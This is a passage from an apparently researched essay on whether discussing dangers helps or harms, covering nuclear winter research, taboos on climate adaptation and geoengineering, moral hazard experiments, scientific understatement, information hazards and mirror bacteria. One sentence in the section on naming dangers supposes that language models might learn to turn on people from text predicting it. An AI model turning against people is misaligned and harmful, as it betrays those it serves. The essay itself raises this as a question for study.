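Kahn was among the colleagues who commented on Ayres's 1965 report, which had one chapter on fire and another on the atmosphere. In its summary, Ayres considered whether dust from explosions near the ground could cool the planet by scattering sunlight back into space. He thought a very large war would most likely lower temperatures by a few degrees for a time, though he didn't rule out a new ice age. The summary's discussion of climate doesn't mention smoke. In *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review of the science, Levi and Rothman found that studies from the mid-1960s had "loosely mentioned" that smoke might severely affect the climate, but nobody calculated the effect until 1982.

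Military planners also neglected fire. CISAC's *Whole World on Fire* summarises Stanford researcher Lynn Eden's finding that, for more than half a century, American war plans counted damage from blast but ignored firestorms, although fire had devastated Hiroshima.

The Swedish journal *Ambio* invited Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, to contribute to a project on the effects of nuclear war. Afterwards, while reviewing a 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, he worried that it had concentrated on dust without taking full account of smoke, according to *The Discovery of Global Warming*. He and John Birks estimated that forest fires lasting two months would put 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles over half the Northern Hemisphere. At noon in summer, the sunlight reaching the ground would fall by a factor of 2 to 150, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental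 Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then added burning cities. The group, known as TTAPS after their surnames, had studied dust storms on Mars, asteroid impacts and volcanoes. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, recalled that their calculations of cooling after eruptions had agreed well with measurements.

Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons, equal to 5 billion tonnes of TNT. For each type of land, they estimated the smoke by multiplying four quantities:

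smoke = area burned × fuel burned per square metre × share of fuel that becomes smoke × share of smoke not rained out

For the outer parts of cities, multiplying 228,000 square kilometres by 15 kilograms per square metre, 4.5% and 75% gives about 115 million tonnes. Forests added 81 million tonnes and city centres 14 million, for a total of 210 million.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Each gram of the smoke absorbs as much light as a black surface of about 2 square metres. The Northern Hemisphere has an area of about 255 trillion square metres, so smoke spread evenly over it would have an absorption depth of

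τ = 2 × 210 trillion / 255 trillion ≈ 1.6

The share of direct sunlight that gets through the smoke is e^−τ, or about 20% when the Sun is overhead. When the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light crosses twice as much smoke, so only about 4% gets through. Soot blocks sunlight but lets most of the Earth's heat escape, which is the reverse of the greenhouse effect.

TTAPS predicted that temperatures in the middle of continents would fall by up to 35°C, to about −23°C. Their model had no oceans, and they estimated that real oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30% inland and 70% on coasts.

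TTAPS also found that a war of only 100 megatons could cause cooling just as sharp, and people often cited this as proof that even a small war could bring on a nuclear winter. Levi and Rothman pointed out that this war was small only in megatons, since the bombs would have to burn the centres of about 1,000 cities, where more than 500 million people lived. TTAPS had also changed their assumptions for this scenario in ways that raised the smoke from city centres nearly tenfold.

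### How cold would it get?

Critics objected that the first model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and handled rain crudely. Later models included oceans, winds and seasons, and many predicted less cooling. Turco, Toon and colleagues argued in their 1990 reappraisal, *Climate and Smoke*, that the corrections had largely offset one another. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) report in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* that studies from that time still predicted average cooling over land of 10 to 20°C.

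The biggest uncertainty is the amount of smoke. When Levi and Rothman combined plausible ranges for all the quantities in the formula, they got anything from 4 to 318 million tonnes.

Since 2007 researchers have mostly studied a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Alan Robock, Toon and colleagues assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. They predicted that the world would cool by about 1.25°C and that rainfall would drop by a tenth. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires instead of assuming an amount of soot. The team found that less than a quarter of a million tonnes would rise above the weather, and predicted no nuclear winter.

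The two groups disagree much more about fire than about climate. When the Los Alamos team put the full 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, the surface in their model also cooled, by up to 2°C. But they had based their simulated fires on a generic American suburb, and Robock and colleagues replied that crowded Indian and Pakistani cities contain more fuel and could produce firestorms. In 2020, researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, predicted a bigger effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than Robock's group had.

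Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence, and their committee reported in June 2025. It did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. The committee accepted that soot high in the atmosphere could stay there for years, cool the surface and damage harvests far from the war, but it gave no figure for how likely or severe this would be. It found particularly large uncertainty about what would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, and how societies would respond. It recommended that different groups run their models on the same scenarios, the largest of which has 2,000 warheads.

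A 21-member United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, the first UN study of this breadth since 1988. According to UNA-UK, 144 countries voted for the study in November 2024, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* treats such opposition as proof that some nuclear powers want to hide how devastating their weapons are. That is possible, but a government might also oppose a study because it expects campaigners to use the results against it.

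### An oversight

Scientists had been studying the environmental effects of nuclear war in public for years before they identified nuclear winter, including fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer, so nuclear winter is mostly not an example of a risk that researchers avoided discussing. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, published a study of what nuclear war would do to civilians. There is no sign that anyone lost standing for mentioning the smoke that would cause nuclear winter.

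Ayres had identified a more likely reason in 1965, when he observed that scientists tend to concentrate on problems they have the technical equipment to solve. Volcanoes were an obvious model for dust, but the smoke calculation required knowledge of weapons, city fires, soot and climate, and few people knew about more than one of these.

Atomic Archive's *Whole World on Fire*, a review of Eden's book, traces the military's neglect of fire to the precision bombing strategy that American planners adopted before the Second World War, and describes organisational resistance to research on fire. Another reviewer, Zimmerman, thought Eden had no good grounds for claiming that planners left fire out deliberately. An organisation can neglect a subject for decades without a plot or a taboo if its methods and habits favour something else.

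The case does better on the sequence test. There had been no nuclear war in the meantime, and scientists already knew that smoke could dim the Sun. In 1950, smoke from a forest fire in western Canada had lowered temperatures in Washington by several degrees. Crutzen found the danger because a journal asked him to think about nuclear war and he could read the 1975 report. He didn't have to break a taboo, but openness still helped him, because an atmospheric chemist could not have spotted the gap in a secret report.

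### Did leaders listen?

Sagan wanted the world's arsenals cut to a level that could not cause a nuclear winter, which he put at between 500 and 2,000 warheads. Ronald Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a 1985 interview and compared it to the "year without a summer" that followed a huge volcanic eruption. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us". The two men signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a class of missiles.

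Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had much influence on these decisions. Reagan used it to justify a missile defence system he already wanted. The Pentagon concluded in 1985 that the findings only strengthened its existing policy of deterrence. An American specialist told Congress that nuclear winter had not visibly changed Soviet strategy or civil defence, and the CIA thought Moscow was using the idea as propaganda. Gorbachev's remark is some evidence of influence, but he made it long afterwards, when having listened to the scientists reflected well on him.

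Sagan's campaigning probably made the science easier to dismiss. Critics already suspected him of using the theory to promote disarmament, and he gave them another reason for suspicion when he published an article for the general public in October 1983, before the technical paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December.

The United States and Russia made large cuts after the Cold War, but not to Sagan's level. New START, the last treaty to limit their arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, or 3,100 between them.

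### A taboo on using the weapons

Nuclear war is also the subject of the best-known taboo on doing something, rather than talking about it. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a widespread belief that it is wrong to use nuclear weapons first helps explain why nobody has used them in war since 1945. The United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, including North Vietnam and, in 1991, Iraq, so fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation.

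Her critics reply that the Soviet Union or China might have retaliated on behalf of an ally, and that the weapons would often have had little military use. The public also looks less opposed to nuclear strikes than a taboo would suggest. In a survey published by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in 2017, about 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers.

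In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on using atomic weapons. The taboo survived, and Tannenwald gives much of the credit to campaigners and non-nuclear countries, who kept talking publicly about what the weapons do to people.

In 1965 Herman Kahn published a ladder of escalation with 44 rungs, 24 of them after a country openly starts using nuclear weapons. Readers could take it as a warning about how wars grow or as a list of options, and the second reading could have weakened the taboo against using nuclear weapons. A writer on Arms Control Wonk (2009) judged that Cold War books on escalation, including Kahn's, relied too much on leaders choosing rationally after the first nuclear explosion. Carol Cohn argued that defence specialists' jargon made it hard for them to think about the victims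 at all.

But on Tannenwald's account, the taboo on using nuclear weapons grew stronger during the decades when people were reading Kahn, so his work can't have weakened it much. The outrage he provoked may even have strengthened it. There is no way to check, because we can't observe how the taboo would have developed without him.

The prospect of nuclear winter gave governments a selfish reason for restraint, since an attacker's own people might starve even if nobody fired back. If the Los Alamos team is right about small wars, that reason will be weaker, and some scientists may be reluctant to say so in public, as Ayres described. People who object to nuclear weapons because of what one bomb did to Hiroshima would have no reason to change their minds.

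## What followed when climate scientists took up subjects they had avoided?

Many climate scientists, and the campaigners who relied on them, deliberately avoided certain subjects, whereas nobody seems to have intentionally kept quiet about the smoke from burning cities. They avoided discussing how people could live with a warmer climate, or how to cool the planet artificially, because they feared that hearing of another remedy would make people less willing to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Writers on climate policy call this worry moral hazard, a term from insurance, where someone who has insured a house against fire may take less care to prevent one. Scientists were also wary of dwelling on the most extreme warming, but mainly because they didn't want to look like alarmists.

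### Living with a warmer climate

Adaptation means preparing for the effects of climate change, for example by improving flood defences or water supplies. It was an ordinary topic in the 1980s. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called it a "kind of laziness". In the *Nature* commentary *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) complained that advocates of emission cuts had come to treat adaptation much as the American religious right treats sex education, as something that would only encourage bad behaviour.

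Some environmentalists took Roger Pielke for a climate sceptic, or worse, because he raised the subject of adaptation. He accepted the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In *LA Times on Adaptation*, Pielke (2008) recalled that he had called scholars in this position "nonskeptical heretics". Adaptation seems to have been a taboo subject, though people never avoided it completely. The 1992 climate convention referred to it several times, and Pielke and Daniel Sarewitz made their case in *The Atlantic Monthly* in 2000. Much of the testimony about the taboo also comes from people who felt wronged by it.

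The taboo seems to have concealed some dangers that have little to do with greenhouse gases. Pielke and colleagues described how officials in the Philippines had begun to worry about the sea rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was causing the land to sink by several centimetres a year, at least ten times as fast. Campaigners often mentioned malaria as a reason to cut emissions, but one study projected that the number of people at risk would double by 2080 without any climate change, and that climate change would add at most 7%.

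International funding rules also excluded risks that predated climate change. Rich countries would help poor ones only with the extra costs of climate change, and only voluntarily. A town that had always flooded could get help with the few centimetres of water that warming added, but not with the rest of the flood.

By 2007 the taboo was already weakening. Developing countries had called for more attention to adaptation in 2002, and the British government's Stern Review had recently called it crucial. Gore later told *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention" but had changed his mind, as Pielke reported in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*.

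Policy changed too. The 2015 Paris Agreement set a global goal for adaptation alongside its temperature limits. The Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries, aims to split its money equally between adaptation and emission cuts. In November 2025, governments called for tripling the money for adaptation by 2035. But the UN Environment Programme estimated that developing countries received $26 billion in international public money for adaptation in 2023, about a twelfth of the minimum it thought they would need each year by 2035.

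Adaptation therefore passes the avoidance and consequence tests fairly well, but the order of events is unclear. Pielke and colleagues thought the taboo was failing because some warming had become unavoidable, more people were living in dangerous places, and poor countries were demanding help. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, also made the subject harder to ignore. Scientists had known for decades that such a flood was bound to come, so the hurricane mostly made people more willing to listen.

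There is little sign that discussing adaptation weakened efforts to cut emissions, as some had feared. Governments adopted the adaptation goal in the same agreement as their most ambitious target for limiting warming. Emissions have kept rising, but they also rose when adaptation was a disreputable subject. Presenting adaptation as a cheap substitute for cutting emissions also requires knowing what it would cost. *Adaptation to Global Warming* (2010) points out that nobody can predict local changes well enough to estimate this, which is a reason to prepare and cut emissions at the same time.

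### Crutzen's last resort

Paul Crutzen, whose calculations with John Birks had started research on nuclear winter, shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on the ozone layer. A decade later he proposed studying how to cool the planet deliberately. His essay, *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006), began with the dilemma that cleaning the air saves lives but makes the planet hotter. Pollution particles kill more than 500,000 people a year, but those formed from the sulphur in fossil fuels also reflect sunlight, which offsets some of the warming from greenhouse gases.

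Crutzen suggested putting a much smaller amount of sulphur in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Particles stay there for a year or two, compared with about a week lower down. He worked out how much would be needed from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991, which cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C the following year. Six months after the eruption, about 6 million tonnes of sulphur remained in the stratosphere and reduced the energy reaching the Earth by 4.5 watts per square metre. Each million tonnes therefore gave

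4.5 / 6 = 0.75 watts per square metre

Removing all the man-made particles from the lower air would add about 1.4 watts per square metre, so cancelling this out would take

1.4 / 0.75 ≈ 1.9 million tonnes

Keeping that much in place would mean adding 1 to 2 million tonnes a year, or 2–4% of the sulphur that people already emitted, at a cost of 25 to 50 billion dollars. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take about 5.3 million tonnes in the stratosphere. Crutzen also considered using soot to create a minor "nuclear winter", which would need less than a fiftieth of the mass. (He had discussed the essay with Robert Ayres, who had asked in 1965 whether dust from a nuclear war might cool the planet.)

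Crutzen warned of damage to the ozone layer, a whiter sky and unexpected effects. He wanted computer models first, and small outdoor tests only if the results were encouraging. He wrote that such research "should not be tabooed", but that nobody should use it to justify inadequate climate policies. He would have much preferred big cuts in emissions, but he thought this was "a pious wish".

These caveats didn't satisfy his colleagues. Mark Lawrence, who had worked with him for years, describes in *Remembering Paul Crutzen* (Lawrence, 2021) a "tremendous backlash" against the draft from scientists who feared it would distract from cutting carbon dioxide. Crutzen shared the worry and revised the essay many times, but insisted on publishing it. According to Eco-Business' *Geoengineering*, an interview with the journalist Eli Kintisch, Ralph Cicerone, president of the US National Academy of Sciences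 and a friend of Crutzen's, had to intervene to get it published. The journal printed six critical commentaries alongside the essay. RealClimate (2006), a blog by climate scientists, explained this unusual step by noting that people who don't want to cut emissions often seize on such ideas.

In 2009 the airline owner Richard Branson said that if there were a geoengineering answer to climate change, the coming climate summit in Copenhagen "wouldn't be necessary" and "we could carry on flying our planes", Prospect reported.

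### Who opened the field?

SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026) collects reflections on Crutzen's essay after 20 years. In it, Ben Kravitz, now a climate modeller at Indiana University, recalls that when he entered the field in 2007, he read every paper ever published on geoengineering in a couple of days. Publications multiplied afterwards, and Govindasamy Bala, who had run some of the first computer simulations of geoengineering, credits the essay for the increase.

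Ina Möller, a political scientist, is more doubtful. She points out in the same collection that official bodies in the US had discussed reflecting sunlight in 1965, 1983 and 1992. Interest was rising again by 2003 and 2004, when research and defence organisations held workshops on it. She thinks these activities may have mattered as much as the essay, and that a Nobel laureate made an ideal figurehead for a change already under way.

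Both could be right about different people, since an official committee can discuss a subject that a young atmospheric scientist wouldn't dare to build a career on. Crutzen had the standing to change that because he belonged to the field whose members were staying quiet, and nobody could say that he didn't understand the stratosphere. Deep-learning researchers, by contrast, could treat Stuart Russell as an outsider.

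Crutzen seems to have underrated at least one danger that research has since exposed. He considered it an advantage that people could stop the injections at short notice and the atmosphere would return to its earlier state within a few years. But if carbon dioxide had built up in the meantime, stopping would make the planet warm abruptly. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe this "termination shock" as apparently the method's largest catastrophic danger. They add that injections might typically turn out better than the warming they offset, but that the worst outcomes could be worse. Anyone who is deciding whether to use the technology, or who wants to forbid it, would need to know this.

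### Does hearing about it weaken support for emission cuts?

Several groups have tested the moral hazard worry directly, and their early results conflicted. In one study, American participants became less supportive of emission cuts after reading about geoengineering. In another, information about geoengineering increased support for a carbon tax. Germans in a third study became more willing to pay for emission cuts, and a fourth study found no effect.

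In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) suspected that differences in method explained some of the conflict. For example, volunteers who know that a study is about climate change may behave differently, and any text about the climate may remind them to care about it. So the researchers told 2,284 Americans, truthfully, that the study was about several topics. Everyone read short texts on abortion and gene editing. Some also read about climate change and solar geoengineering, others about climate change and ordinary ways to cut emissions, and the rest about racism.

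Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions on the texts, and could then give money to climate charities. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also recorded whether they clicked on links to climate petitions, supported a carbon tax and intended to reduce their own emissions. Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference to any of these measures, and further tests gave evidence against any sizeable effect. The sums were tiny, but this is one of the better designs because it measured behaviour as well as opinions.

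*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) used about 340,000 observations from a large American environmental group's Facebook advertisements to compare how often people "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter after seeing different messages. Among users interested in the environment, for example, 2.46% liked the page after an advertisement presenting geoengineering as part of "rational" policy, compared with 2.59% after a similar one about clean technology, a difference too small to be meaningful.

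Extreme messages sometimes affected responses. Facebook identified some users as interested in geoengineering or in "chemtrails", the conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray chemicals. These users were more likely to respond when the advertisement called geoengineering an excuse invented by "Big Oil" than when it called it sensible. But this comparison is based on roughly 14 likes against 3, and it is unclear what a like means. Merk and Wagner would have read extra likes for the version that called geoengineering sensible as a sign that it was displacing emission cuts, but someone could click because they wanted both.

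The newest large experiment had similar results. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) gave balanced information to 2,509 US residents and found no average change in support for cutting emissions. Support may have risen among people who had been less keen. Participants also became more inclined to see climate change as a daunting problem that can't be solved without cutting emissions, perhaps because a proposal as drastic as dimming the Sun makes the problem seem serious.

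The cost that Crutzen's colleagues feared has mostly not appeared among ordinary people who read a fair description of geoengineering once, but that isn't quite the case they had in mind. Governments and oil companies have far more influence over emissions than individual members of the public, and online experiments can't show what an oil company would do with a promising technology. Wagner himself told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action*, 2024) that what vested interests want matters much more than public opinion.

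People may also overestimate the moral hazard in others. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a game in which players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, but players acting as policymakers somewhat expected it of them. If real officials think the same way, they may withhold information to protect a public that would have handled it well.

### Forbidding use, and testing outdoors

Opponents of geoengineering have increasingly turned from discouraging discussion to seeking formal rules. In 2010, 193 governments agreed to what C2G's *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering* calls a "de facto" moratorium on climate-related geoengineering. In 2022 a group of scholars proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would agree not to deploy it, fund its development, grant patents on it or allow outdoor experiments. The scholars argued that the risks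 are poorly understood, that no existing institution could control the world's temperature fairly, and that the hope of a technical fix weakens the will to cut emissions.

Some opponents of research into climate modification think the research itself is dangerous because it creates careers, patents and eventually a lobby. Jeroen Oomen, a political scientist, made a similar point in Utrecht University's *Researching a technofix for the climate is dangerous. Or maybe it’s essential?* He rejected the comparison with fire insurance because insurance doesn't make a house more likely to burn, whereas he thinks this research makes catastrophe more likely. Economists would say that insurance does make fires somewhat more likely, which is what moral hazard originally meant, and that people usually buy it anyway, so Oomen still has to show that the added risk outweighs what researchers might learn.

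A non-use agreement would leave people free to discuss geoengineering, but outdoor tests start to put it into practice. Such tests have been rare. Harvard abandoned a planned balloon experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments, but Florida outlawed releasing substances to change the weather or climate that same year.

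Some private companies have already started work on cooling the planet. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in 2022 and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. Stardust, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, raised 60 million dollars in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. The balloons are far too small to affect the global climate. But investors in cooling technology are the kind of vested interest that Wagner worries about, and they arrived only after scientists had made the subject respectable. In 2026 Lawrence still thought it too early to judge whether Crutzen had been wise to speak out, because so much remains unknown about how cooling would affect rainfall, regional temperatures and the ozone layer.

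### Erring on the side of least drama

Critics often accuse climate scientists of exaggerating when they discuss the dangers of climate change. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared past forecasts with what happened and concluded that scientists more often understate them, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". In 2001, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 a year. Brysse and her colleagues think scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones because their profession values restraint.

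One of their examples shows how a scientist might learn to hold back. In February 1992 NASA researchers warned that a severe ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured the chemicals that destroy ozone, and the chemistry was right, but the late winter was warmer than expected and the hole did not appear. A *Washington Times* editorial called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic", and another government scientist compared the affair to Chicken Little, who thought the sky was falling. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases on the subject until it had "a complete story to tell". A hole comparable to some over Antarctica did open over the Arctic in 2011.

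Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses about future climate change had often been more severe than the figures in IPCC reports. If so, some of them were doing what Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, though to protect the credibility of their warnings as well as their own reputations. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, recalled that industry had "absolutely vilified" the lead author of a chapter blaming humans for global warming. He thought this had made others more cautious, much as the treatment of the Americans who studied controlled drinking had served as a warning.

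The West Antarctic ice sheet is a more ambiguous case. Its collapse could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. When the IPCC was preparing its 2007 report, parts of the ice were changing much faster than its models predicted. The IPCC scientists no longer trusted the models, so they left any future acceleration of the ice out of their main estimate and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as 2 metres. The IPCC scientists told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement they could with their evidence. That may be true, but a reader who saw only the 59-centimetre figure would have been badly misled about how high the sea might rise.

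The pattern has other possible explanations. Brysse and colleagues looked at only a few forecasts and acknowledge that predictions may lag because climate change is accelerating. The IPCC's first report also predicted too much warming. And restraint is weaker than a taboo, since scientists openly studied the ice sheet and criticised the IPCC for leaving it out. The IPCC responded in its 2021 report, saying it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, though better research on ice had also contributed to the change.

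### Are the hottest futures neglected?

*Climate Endgame* took the complaint further. Kemp and colleagues reported that the world was on course for 2.1 to 3.9°C of warming by 2100, yet IPCC reports mentioned warming of at least 3°C less often than its likelihood justified. They wanted researchers to study whether such warming could cause mass deaths, the collapse of societies or even human extinction. The closest existing attempts at such a study were popular science books.

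They are concerned because harm may grow much faster than temperature. In any given year with 2°C of warming, there is a 7% chance that the four biggest maize-growing regions will lose more than a tenth of their production. At 4°C, the chance is 86%. A food shortage on that scale could set off other crises, such as wars, and a society already struggling might not recover from a nuclear war or a pandemic.

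Kemp and colleagues partly blame the neglect of worst cases on a habit of avoiding drama. They also give two ordinary reasons. Researchers studied warming of 1.5°C and 2°C because governments had set those targets, and chains of disasters are difficult to model. They hoped that knowing the worst cases would spur people to act, as they believe knowledge of nuclear winter did in the 1980s, though the evidence for that precedent is weak.

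Pielke, who had once complained that another climate subject was taboo, thought catastrophe was getting too much attention. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022), he and two colleagues agreed that researchers should study catastrophes. But they pointed out that two very similar, extremely high-emission scenarios, which many experts now consider implausible, account for about half of all mentions of scenarios in the IPCC's recent volumes on impacts. They preferred to treat a more moderate scenario, with 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, as a plausible upper end. Economists estimate that this much warming would do damage equal to about 2% to 15% of the world's income, though most countries would still be much richer than today.

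In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp and colleagues argued that a scenario describes only emissions, so counting scenarios doesn't measure how often researchers assess a catastrophe. This seems right. A biologist can use the hottest scenario to predict where a beetle will live in 2090 without considering whether governments would survive. But Burgess and colleagues are also right that someone who reads many such papers could conclude that the hottest future is the expected one. Researchers can overuse an extreme scenario while still giving too little thought to what it would mean for people.

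The avoidance test therefore gives a mixed result. Scientists have had no difficulty publishing on very high emissions, but few have studied collapse or extinction in any detail. It is too soon to apply the other two tests with much confidence, because the work that Kemp and colleagues called for has had little time to affect decisions.

Burgess and colleagues also worry about what frightened people and governments do. They cite distress among the young and mistaken forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy, with as many as 100 million coerced abortions. If that figure is anywhere near correct, a false alarm can do as much harm as many real disasters. But the governments that used coercion were acting on predictions that forecasters had presented as almost certain. Researchers who study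 societal collapse would give governments less of an excuse for coercion if they also said how unlikely they thought collapse was.

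## Can naming a danger help bring it about?

A warning can do harm by being wrong, as the overpopulation forecasts did, but it can also make the disaster it describes more likely. Someone who wants to hurt people may get the idea from the warning, or an ambitious company may hear that a technology could end the world and decide to build it first. Language models might also learn to turn on us from articles predicting that AI will, because they are trained on text from the internet.

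### Al-Zawahiri's reading

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief, Mohammed Atef, about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy quotes him as writing that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easy they were to make. The two men started a weapons programme the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

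This is the best-known evidence that a warning can inspire the people it warns about. Biological weapons were already public knowledge, so any harm would have come from drawing attention to them.

Al-Zawahiri's claim can't be literally true, though. A Japanese cult's deadly nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 was news all over the world, and bin Laden had his own ambitions, calling it a religious duty to acquire such weapons. There is also no good evidence that the programme ever produced a usable biological weapon. Still, the message suggests that what a warning emphasises matters. Telling the public that a weapon is simple to make also tells a poor organisation that it can afford to try. An official who said only that the country needed more vaccines would have given al-Zawahiri less encouragement.

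### When anyone can publish

Well-meaning people can also release something dangerous. Suppose five laboratories discover the same fact, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each considers the question in good faith, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59, or about 41%

With 20 laboratories, it is 88%. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, and Beckstead's guidelines recommended work on it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much, because everyone else valued the item less. In the same way, the laboratory that publishes is likely to be the one that most underestimated the harm.

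The journal version of the argument, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a norm against acting alone in such cases. If the five laboratories voted and followed the majority, they would decide wrongly only if at least three made the same mistake, and the chance of that is 0.9%.

The 41% depends on the mistakes being independent. Scientists who had the same training and read the same papers will often make the same mistakes, and if all five laboratories always did, the chance would fall back to 10%. The example also assumes that publishing is wrong. Suppose instead that the fact is a danger everyone needs to know about, and each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly keeping quiet. The warning is then almost certain to come out if any laboratory may publish alone, but there is a 41% chance that it won't if all five have to agree.

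Majority voting works well in both cases if people vote for what they think, but under a taboo they may not. The first student to report the smoke in Latané and Darley's experiment acted alone, and a rule to follow the group would have kept everyone in the room. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting without the group's consent in general. That seems too strong when the act is publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, which nobody can take back once it is online. But anyone who uses the curse to argue for silence should check whether the group would be judging the danger or only avoiding embarrassment.

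A researcher who is unsure can get most of the benefit of a vote by privately asking a few people from different fields, including some who are likely to disagree.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Scientists might one day build a bacterium from the mirror images of these molecules. Some had begun early work towards this, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which could make them useful as medicines.

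In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explained that immune systems depend on the shapes of molecules and might largely fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. Many of the predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The group couldn't rule out deadly infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had at first doubted that the risk was major, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that scientists rarely warn against a technology they have spent years working towards.

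Publishing told the whole world about a possible weapon. That risk was easier to accept because Adamala and colleagues thought the technology was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major advances, which left time to act before anyone could misuse the idea. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, James Smith, one of the 38, cited cost estimates of $500 million to $1 billion. That is over 100,000 times al-Zawahiri's budget, but a government could afford it, and Smith took the figure as a reason to start discussing the danger now.

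Staying silent would also have carried risks. Researchers were working towards mirror life without knowing that it might be dangerous, and a private warning to a few laboratories wouldn't have reached a student who took up the subject the following year. Funders wouldn't have known to refuse to fund such work unless someone had warned them. Secrecy would also have achieved little, because other scientists had already raised the possibility of danger in print.

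The decision is harder to defend for the long technical report that accompanied the warning, because the report covered feasibility as well as risks. A short statement would have revealed less, but biologists would have had to take the danger on trust when asked to abandon a line of research. Adamala and colleagues also wanted critics to look for mistakes, and said they would change their recommendation if compelling evidence showed that mirror life wasn't so dangerous. EAF, by contrast, had directed its most worrying arguments into private documents.

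The group asked governments and funders not to permit or support research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and suggested controls on some technologies that such research would need. It proposed no new limits on using individual mirror molecules in medicine.

Institutions have responded mostly by holding discussions. Smith now directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and organisers planned meetings in Britain, Singapore and elsewhere for scientists to examine the findings. After a workshop on laboratory safety and security, Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, argued for a new understanding between science and society about such work. To encourage recruits, Smith told 80,000 Hours that a newcomer could probably become their country's expert on mirror-life policy within a few weeks or months, which also shows how few people governments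 could call on.

Mirror life doesn't really pass the avoidance test, because biologists had mostly overlooked its dangers and there is no sign that they lost standing by raising them. The case does much better on the other two tests. Nobody had built a mirror bacterium, so analysis and discussion, rather than an accident, changed scientists' minds, and those who had wanted to create one now oppose doing so. The case would be good evidence for open discussion even if nobody had broken a taboo.

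### Did the warnings start a race?

Nobody expects to get rich from mirror bacteria, but investors who read a warning about superintelligence learn that a machine smarter than all of us may be possible and could make its owners enormously powerful.

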